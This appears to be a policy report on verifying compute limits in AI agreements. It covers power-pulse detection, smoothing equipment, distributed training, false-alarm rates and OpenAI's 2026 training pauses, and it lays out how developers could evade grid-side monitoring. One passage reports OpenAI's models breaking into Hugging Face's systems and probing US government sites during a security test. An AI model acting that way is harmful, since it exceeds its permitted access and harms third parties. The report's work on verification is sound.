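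One of the three main ways data center operators can smooth the load is to fill the dips with useless calculations. Meta's software does this continuously and draws up to 800 watts per GB200. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the training pulses from a site-wide cluster and slowed training by less than 3%. They were trying to protect the grid, not evade detection, so a detector built to find faint pulses might still find some trace. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes similar software that the company could install on its existing machines.

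The chip itself can also keep its power above a set floor. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a floor at 90% of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Both methods also affect estimates based on total energy, because they use electricity for work that contributes nothing to the model.

The third method is to store energy during the dips and release it during the peaks. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with 65 joules of storage per chip. In a test, they largely eliminated the variations on the grid side and reduced peak demand by 30%. A rough calculation shows what 65 joules can do. If a chip's power swings by *A* watts and it computes for a share *d* of each cycle of *T* seconds, flattening the load takes

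stored energy = A × d × (1 − d) × T

Flattening a 300-watt swing that repeats once a second, with two-thirds of the time spent computing, takes about 67 joules of storage. A two-second cycle would need twice as much, so capacitors of this size can't fully flatten slow, deep swings. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes adding a battery system to each rack, which would spread changes that take milliseconds over 30 seconds or more.

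Smoothing equipment is becoming standard. Nvidia also includes rack-level capacitors in its Vera Rubin systems. Oracle says some of Nvidia's built-in smoothing features last only one to two years, depending on use, but Choukse and colleagues consider the expected life of the GB200's feature reasonable compared with a chip's usual five years. If the feature wore out or an operator turned it off to save energy, the pulse would reappear, and a monitor could mistake it for the start of a new training run.

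### Electricity and training in other places

Utility records understate a site's power use when the site generates some of its own electricity. Suppose a site takes 100 megawatts from the grid, and its owner then starts up 60 megawatts of gas generators. The utility's figure falls to 40 megawatts even though the chips are doing as much computation as before. If this happens in the month when a training pause begins, the records appear to confirm the pause.

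Grid operators face this problem over shorter periods. After a brief drop in voltage, a data center may switch to batteries or backup generators, and California ISO notes that from the grid this looks like a sudden loss of load.

Better reporting could fill part of the gap. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert in May 2026 that also covers computing located next to power plants. EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* says the alert directs grid planners to collect data on how much of a customer's load is computing, how fast the load changes, and how its backup power is set up. But Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* says the recommended measures are voluntary. The alert's purpose is to protect the grid, so a monitor of AI limits would need permission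 to use the data.

Spreading training over several sites also weakens indicators, because each site shows only part of the run. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 32 megawatts. Split evenly over four sites, it needs 8 megawatts at each, too little for satellite images to reliably reveal a data center. A rule applied to each site separately would count only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP per site.

By 2025, a single training job could already use more than 100,000 chips and extend over several data centers on the same grid, according to Choukse and colleagues. Meta's 83,000-chip cluster, part of a planned 1-gigawatt cluster, occupies five buildings of about 30 megawatts each. Such sites are too large to escape notice, but a monitor who metered only one building could easily underestimate the run.

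A separate concern is that a developer could hide training by spreading it over many small sites. Chips that exchange data at every step need very fast connections, which are expensive over long distances. Koopmanschap and Barten expect distributed training to become easier with methods that need less bandwidth, possibly even on consumer graphics cards. They don't estimate how large such a run could be.

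If distant sites exchanged data at every step, their power would rise and fall at the same rate. A monitor with fast meters at all of them could compare the readings and might recognize that the sites were working on a single run. Methods that exchange data only occasionally would make the readings match less closely.

Electricity use can also shift between sites for innocent reasons. *From Grid to Chip* describes a test in which a 130-kilowatt cluster cut its power or shifted work to other locations when the grid needed it, while maintaining service for its most important jobs. If larger data centers did the same, a fall in electricity use at one site might mean only that the work had moved.

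### Why the readings rarely reveal intent

Evasion can defeat any of the three requirements for an indicator. A developer can defeat response, so that the reading no longer rises with the forbidden activity, for instance by using energy storage to remove the pulse or by training where nobody is measuring. A developer can take advantage of poor specificity by hiding training in a busy data center, where customers' requests already make the reading vary. And a developer can defeat stability by letting a monitor calibrate on one kind of work and then doing another. This is possible because the energy per operation varies over a 25-fold range, which also explains the high values of β.

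Drift can produce each of these readings. Suppose the pulse disappears from a site's power draw on the day a training pause begins. The company may have stopped training, or it may have turned on smoothing equipment, either to meet a utility's rule or to hide a run. These cases can look identical from the grid side, and finding the equipment would not show which one occurred, because honest companies also have good reason to install it.

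Widespread smoothing also makes the absence of a pulse much weaker evidence that no training run is under way. The detector of Kimpson and colleagues misses at most 4% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, and raises no alarm in 99% of recordings without a main training run. The lack of an alarm is therefore about 25 times as likely when there is no run as when there is one. If half of all training sites installed equipment that removes the pulse completely, without intending to hide anything, the detector would miss about 52% of runs. The lack of an alarm would then be less than twice as likely without a run as with one.

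Other workloads could also be mistaken for training, which could lead to false accusations. Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100's own power controller produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever its load varied. Large batches of inference can be periodic too. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) gives some support to the assumption that ordinary inference differs from training, saying that it doesn't cause similar patterns at the scale of a whole facility.

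Timing helps somewhat to distinguish innocent changes from cheating. Drift from new chips should appear when the chips arrive, and smoothing should start when the operator installs or turns on the equipment. A company could document both dates. But it could also start cheating on those dates, so the documents would show only that an innocent explanation was possible.

### Repairing an indicator

The most direct remedy for drift is recalibration. Inspectors would visit a sample of sites, establish how much computing the chips had done, and update the conversion used for the other sites. Meta already corrects its own power readings in a similar way. The power supplies in its racks consistently report too much power, so its engineers adjust the readings using more accurate sensors on the panels that feed several racks. Inspectors would need more than a second power sensor because they have to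 work out computation from power. They would also need records of the chips, number formats and workloads, which companies often regard as trade secrets.

The sample also has to resemble the other sites. A conversion measured at an H100 site would be useless at a Rubin site, and an operator who knew its site was the reference could run it unusually during the visit. Inspectors would have to return whenever a company changed its chips or training methods. Kimpson and colleagues suggest listing each facility's harmless periodic signals, like the lists gravitational-wave researchers keep for their instruments. Making the list would require access to the equipment, and a developer that knew its contents could train at one of the listed rates.

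Using several indicators together can also help, if they fail for different reasons. Electricity from on-site generators doesn't appear in utility records, but a thermal image can show the generators' heat. If three independent indicators each missed 30% of violations, only 2.7% of violations would escape all three. In practice, their errors often have a common cause. More efficient chips reduce electricity use, waste heat and the need for cooling towers, so indicators based on these could all underestimate the same site's compute. Chip purchases would be a better addition, but a monitor would need confidential sales records to track them. More indicators also mean more false alarms. If any one alarm were enough to flag a site, three independent indicators that each wrongly flagged 5% of compliant sites would together flag about 14%.

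Unannounced observation makes it harder to behave well only while someone is watching. A satellite operator can vary when it takes images without anyone's permission, within the limits of the orbit. Surprise visits to a building require a right of entry agreed in advance, and inspectors might arrive while the chips are processing customers' private data. Inspectors also can't recover a computation that finished the day before. Unannounced observation doesn't correct for honest drift either, because inspectors still need an up-to-date way to convert a reading into the quantity it stands for.

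Moving the meter closer to the chips solves part of the smoothing problem. Kimpson and colleagues propose placing one between the energy storage and the chips, where the pulse is still present. A meter on the storage itself would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside each rack, as in Nvidia's newer systems, inspectors would need many more meters, and installers would need access to the racks. Moving the meter doesn't help when software fills the dips, because the chips themselves then draw steady power. A much faster probe might still find other signs of training.

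Grid operators are already asking for faster meters. California ISO proposes high-resolution instruments at every main transformer that serves a large load. They would send measurements to the local transmission company in real time, and the company could request recordings of disturbances for at least 30 days. Grid operators in Texas and Alberta have comparable requirements. Such instruments typically take tens of readings a second, and the training detector needs only two. But they are on the grid side of any smoothing equipment, so they would measure the load after smoothing, and power generated on site can bypass them.

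Fast measurements also reveal more than a monthly total does. The rate of the pulse depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each step and how the chips are connected. A rival that obtained the recording might learn something about all three. The parties could have a sealed device analyze the readings and report only whether it had found a pulse, but they would then have to trust the device and agree on who could open it after an alarm.

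## What a monitoring scheme built on proxies could catch

People who design AI agreements have mostly assumed that outside indicators are too weak to settle whether someone is complying. Their proposals use satellite images and power data to find places worth inspecting, or to check what a developer has declared. They rely on inspectors, auditors or devices attached to the chips to determine compliance.

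### What the proposals ask of outside indicators

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellites and five include power monitoring, but seven include on-site inspections. This mix goes back at least to the 2024 review by Wasil and colleagues, which combined satellites, aircraft and power data with inspections of data centers and chip factories.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because distributed training could let many small sites act as one large one. Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to tell from power consumption what a chip is doing if a well-funded state is trying to cheat, although temporary access to the code would help. They were more hopeful about limiting the connections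 between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, which could carry text answers to customers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would then check the cables instead of inferring the work from power readings.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes power meters as a cross-check. A developer declares what its chips did, and a verifier repeats some of that work on trusted machines. Meters inside the data center are used to estimate the total work done, and the declared work has to add up to that total. These sensors are one of six "layers" of verification. The others are security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is supposed to verify compliance on its own once fully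 built. Satellite images, like other public information, only supplement these layers.

Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. It will probably be possible to circumvent the technical layers until research advances considerably, while whistleblower programs and interviews need little preparation. A more detailed design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, also relies on network taps, repeated computation and physical monitoring.

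The strictest limit is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. To find existing chips, governments would use power data and open-source intelligence alongside supply-chain records, mandatory reports and whistleblowers. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would then have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

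According to Koopmanschap and Barten, three other proposals set higher limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre set the limit at 10^27, as did Miotti and colleagues.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, made a different kind of proposal in November 2026. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit short of switching the chips off requires knowing what all of a company's computing is for, because the company could otherwise do the forbidden work on computing that nobody checks. One such limit is a 10% cap on the share of computing used for AI research.

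*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the disclosures would work. A company would log every job with its chip-hours, chip type, and who started it. It would then sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and other research, and estimate how much capacity was idle. It could publish the result every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the research it had classed as harmless. An outside auditor would check the disclosure.

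Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of this audit too weak to verify a slowdown. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. The 6% figure is a design target that no company has yet tested under a real cap.

None of these schemes treats an outside indicator as proof that a developer is complying.

### How small a violation can be

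Whether an indicator can fill even these modest roles depends on how much computing a violation needs. We assume that each H100-equivalent draws 1 kilowatt, has a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and runs at 40% utilization. At that rate it performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days.

| Limit on one run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in 90 days | Approximate power | Share of a 1-gigawatt site |
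|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.3 MW | 0.03% |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 MW | 0.3% |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 MW | 3% |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 320 MW | 32% |

Satellite images reliably reveal data centers only above about 10 megawatts. A site of that size could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 3 days, 10^25 in about 29 days, 10^26 in more than nine months, and 10^27 in almost eight years. Satellites could therefore help a good deal with a limit of 10^27, since a hidden site would have to be far larger than 10 megawatts to break it within a few months. They could not support a limit of 10^24, which a site with a few hundred chips could break.

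The highest limit is the easiest to check but the least protective. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because improved training methods keep producing more capable models from the same compute. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used four to five times that amount. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would permit a training run about 25 times larger than Llama 3.1's.

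A developer could also break a limit inside a large, known site. Suppose the site has 1 gigawatt of power, or a million H100-equivalents, and an outsider's estimate of the computing its declared work needed could be off by 10%. A 10% error amounts to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That is three times California's threshold and 300 times the limit in the draft treaty. To rule out a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP at this site, the estimate would have to be accurate to within 0.3%. A good electricity meter can measure kilowatt-hours nearly that accurately, but they can't be converted to computation with similar accuracy.

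Even a perfect meter leaves room for the hidden computation that Kimpson and colleagues expressed as β. For a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents over 90 days, their lowest value, 0.059, gives

0.059 × 100,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 4.6 × 10^25 operations

So even under the most favorable assumptions, which include the verifier repeating the declared work on its own chips, a run well above 10^25 could go unnoticed, though one of 10^26 would be noticed. If the verifier knows only the declared work's number format, β is 1.16 and the amount of compute the verifier can't rule out rises to about 9 × 10^26.

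These figures are rough because Kimpson and colleagues measured β only on A100s. β also counts the operations the hardware performs, as a share of peak capacity, so the 40% utilization in the other calculations doesn't apply to it. Some of those operations, such as steps a chip repeats to save memory, don't count toward a model's training compute.

The audited disclosures would leave a gap of a similar size. If the 6% error refers to a company's total computing, then at a company with a million H100-equivalents the error amounts to 60,000 of them, enough for almost 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A company that reported meeting Lifland's 10% cap exactly might be using 16%. But the disclosures are meant to slow research as a whole, and the error is tolerable for that purpose. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of computing that goes to making models more capable falls from 66% to 20%, a drop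 that an auditor could easily detect even with an error of 6 points.

### When most alarms are false

A scheme that watches many honest sites will raise false alarms, and someone has to investigate them. The simulated power detector caught 87% of the best-disguised training runs within a day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of days without a training run. The world has roughly 1,000 data centers above 10 megawatts. Suppose the detector monitors that many sites, all of which have promised to stop training, and one of them is cheating.

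On an average day the detector should produce 0.87 real alarms and 999 × 0.001, or about 1.0, false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 1.0) ≈ 47%

So an inspector who followed up an alarm would find an honest site slightly more than half the time. That is a very good rate for an inspection program, but nowhere near good enough to justify sanctions based on the alarm alone.

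The figure also holds for only one day. If the detector's errors on different days were independent, over 90 days it would flag about 86 honest sites at least once, and at most one cheater. About 1% of the flagged sites would then be real cases. One remedy is to act only when a site triggers the alarm two days in a row. A real run that the detector can recognize should easily do that. The expected number of honest sites flagged over the whole period would fall to about 0.09, so most flagged sites would again be real cases.

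That remedy fails if a compliant site has a lasting reason to look suspicious. A company that processes a large batch of documents every night could trigger the alarm every night, and waiting for a second alarm would make the inspectors more confident in a mistaken suspicion.

### Combining indicators

Koopmanschap and Barten expect combining independent methods to improve the chance of finding hidden sites. It can also reduce false alarms if inspectors act only when two indicators agree. Suppose the second indicator is a mismatch between a site's power use and its customer traffic, and that it catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites.

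If the two indicators make errors independently, then in the example above both would flag, on average, 0.87 × 0.7 = 0.61 violations and 1.0 × 0.05 = 0.05 honest sites. Requiring both would raise the share of flagged sites that are real violations from 47% to 92%, but the scheme would catch only 61% of violations instead of 87%.

But the nightly document processing could produce both signs at once. It might make the site's power pulse like training, and it uses a lot of electricity without bringing visitors to a website. If half of the power detector's false alarms have causes like this that always trigger the second indicator too, about 0.52 honest sites would trigger both. Only 54% of the sites that trigger both would be real cases, so the second indicator would add very little, and the scheme would still miss more violations than before.

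A cause that affects several proxies at once can also make it look as if everyone is complying. In November 2026, a fall in AI stocks wiped out about $3 trillion in value. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, attribute the fall to doubts about whether AI revenue would ever match the investment, and expect data centers to grow more slowly as a result. They cite an October forecast by the research firm Gartner that infrastructure spending through 2030 would total $7 trillion, against $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If developers had declared a limit on their computing that month, chip orders, construction and electricity use might all have weakened over the following year. An outsider could have counted these as three separate signs of restraint, even though investors' doubts explained all of them.

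The main advantage of the six layers is that they would mostly fail for unrelated reasons. Equipment that smooths a site's power draw can disguise a training run on every grid-side meter, but it doesn't stop an engineer from reporting it. The engineer might instead stay silent out of loyalty or fear.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice announced that it had voluntarily paused some of its training. Neither pause came with a plan for outsiders to check it, so both are a fair test of what public indicators could have shown.

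The earlier pause came after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates it to July. OpenAI described it in the past tense on August 18. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs continued. It had also stopped some uses of its most capable models in its research clusters, and was moving safety work to more secure systems first so that it could resume.

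The September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the newest generation of models, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in a Beijing business newspaper. It applied only to internal research, and ChatGPT and the public API kept running. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later gave the dates as September 20 to October 1. Condon had reported on September 26 that the decision came only hours after a disclosure the day before.

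A five-day difference is large for an eleven-day pause. Outsiders who compared power use before and after the announcement would have counted almost half of the pause as part of the baseline. In the earlier case, outsiders learned of the two weeks only afterward, so they could have checked only if someone had already been collecting readings.

The exceptions would have been a bigger problem. OpenAI allowed smaller training runs in the summer, so detecting a pulse would not have shown a violation. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of inference, so stopping it changes the power pattern less than stopping ordinary training would.

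Total power might hardly have changed either. Imagine that a company uses 1 gigawatt and that 30% of its chips were doing the paused work. Assume that an idle chip still accounts for 30% of its normal power and that a chip serving customers uses 90% as much as one that is training. If the chips stand idle, the company's power falls by

0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 21%, or 210 megawatts

If they all switch to serving customers, it falls by

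0.3 × (1 − 0.9) = 3%, or 30 megawatts

An expanding company could make up that 3% in a few weeks. If its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported for the industry, and its hardware became 40% more efficient a year, its power use would rise by about 2.4% every two weeks.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI moved chips in this way, and research clusters may not be easy to open to customers at short notice. But the company did have a use for the chips. On September 11, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save capacity for existing ones.

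Safeguards also use power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, so a company that became more careful could use more electricity for the same research.

Releases were easier to follow. On September 28 OpenAI said it was delaying its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of its researchers' safety concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Any customer could see whether the model was on offer. But releases are weak evidence of whether training has stopped. The French news site Le Recul reported in *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) that OpenAI released a new model four days after announcing the September pause. OpenAI could have finished training that model before the pause began, though the timing looks bad.

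OpenAI also said it would resume training only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that no electricity meter could test. Auditors with access to the company's job records could have checked fairly easily whether the training stopped. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for government measures to "facilitate monitoring and coordination" of a slower pace, so the company seems to accept that its announcements are not enough.

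### Which limits are easiest to check

The following ranking runs from the easiest limit to check to the hardest. It assumes that outsiders have only indicators they can collect from outside the building, including a fast power meter where the developer or its government allows one.

| Declared limit | Most useful outside indicator | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown of large sites | Heat, cooling fans and power supply | Small or hidden sites |
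| Holding back a public release | Trying to use the model | Use inside the company |
| Cap on the size of sites or on chips held | Satellite images and chip sales | A moderate excess, or a small hidden site |
| Training pause at sites that keep serving customers | Fast power meter | Smoothed or well-disguised runs |
| Cap on research's share of computing | Revenue and customer traffic | All but very large violations |
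| FLOP cap on one run | Total energy, number of chips | Most runs inside a large, busy site |

Proxies could most clearly catch violations of a full shutdown, because no legitimate computing would remain to confuse the readings. Almost any sustained heat or power use would need an explanation, whatever the chips were computing and however efficient they were. Koopmanschap and Barten call complete shutdown the reliable last resort for sites that inspectors already control, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably have to work this way, with inspectors and satellites confirming that data centers were off. The allowance for lights and security systems should still be small, because 1 percent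 of a 1-gigawatt site's power is 10 megawatts, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month.

The cost of that certainty is that customers lose the service too, which is why other proposals try to keep the chips running.

A cap on the size of sites keeps some of the simplicity of a shutdown. Miotti et al. and Aguirre would limit processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second, as well as total training compute. If those figures mean the peak 16-bit speed of one site, they correspond to 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 and 100 megawatts. Satellites could probably find a site that broke the higher limit by a wide margin, but the lower limit is at the edge of what they can reliably detect. A site that kept to the lower limit would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit would achieve much of what the training limit is meant to achieve and be far easier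 to check. Training one model across several sites would weaken the speed limit, and so would faster chips that use less power.

A training pause ranks in the middle because its checkability depends so much on exceptions like OpenAI's.

The cap on research's share ranks next to last for outsiders, although it might rank near the top for auditors with access to the company's logs. Access would also help with a cap on a single run, which a developer could try to evade by splitting a large run into pieces that each stay below the threshold. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think this is probably detectable using data that cloud providers could realistically have. That would help a regulator who can require cloud companies to cooperate, but not when a developer owns its data centers and controls the records. An outsider can't tell from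 a busy site's total energy use how many runs took place, let alone which operations belonged to each run.

The size of the cap could change this ranking. A limit of 10^27 FLOP on one run is easier to check than a pause that allows exceptions, because breaking the limit within 90 days would take about a third of a gigawatt of power. A limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would still be the hardest to check.

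### Deterrence and false confidence

Supporters of imperfect monitoring can argue that it doesn't have to catch every cheater to discourage most of them. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, cheating pays on average only when

(1 − p) × gain from cheating > p × loss if caught

With a 30% chance of detection, cheating stops being worthwhile once the loss from being caught is about 2.3 times the gain. A listed company that had misled its investors might well face a loss that large. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies publish their compute disclosures through a channel that carries penalties for false statements, and eventually in their financial reports. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully, to avoid finding out later that they had published false ones. This checking would provide some of the benefit before any audit took place.

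The argument is weaker for governments. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from a forbidden model might not be deterred by any penalty. Deterrence also requires a response to alarms, which Koopmanschap and Barten note their analysis does not specify. If about half of alarms are false, the response has to begin with an inspection, and the detector would do much less to deter a developer that can refuse one.

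The opposing worry is that weak monitoring makes honest parties relax. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is training in secret. It installs a detector that it believes catches 87% of runs, with a 0.1% false alarm rate, and the detector raises no alarm. The government should then put the chance of cheating at about 3%. But if the detector really catches only 30% of runs, because the rival has smoothing equipment or a better disguise, the chance is about 15%. The government's estimate is a fifth of what it should be, and it may hold back its own program or cancel intelligence work as a result.

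Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if hidden facilities can't be found, a scheme monitors only the computing that its members choose to show. Dean and Larsen also worry about mistakes that involve no outright lie. A company under pressure to report less research might gradually classify more of it as safety work, or do more of it on another company's chips, so that the published share falls while the research continues. Each decision might look reasonable to the people making it.

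Both effects are plausible, and no AI scheme has run long enough to show which is larger. Weak monitoring seems easier to justify for companies than for rival states, since a court or regulator can punish a company and demand its records. Among states, the danger of false confidence grows as each side gives up more because it trusts the readings. A government can reduce that danger by estimating in advance how often its detector would miss a run by a determined opponent, and by testing the detector with planted violations. If the detector misses most of them, a lack of alarms is little evidence that the other side is complying.
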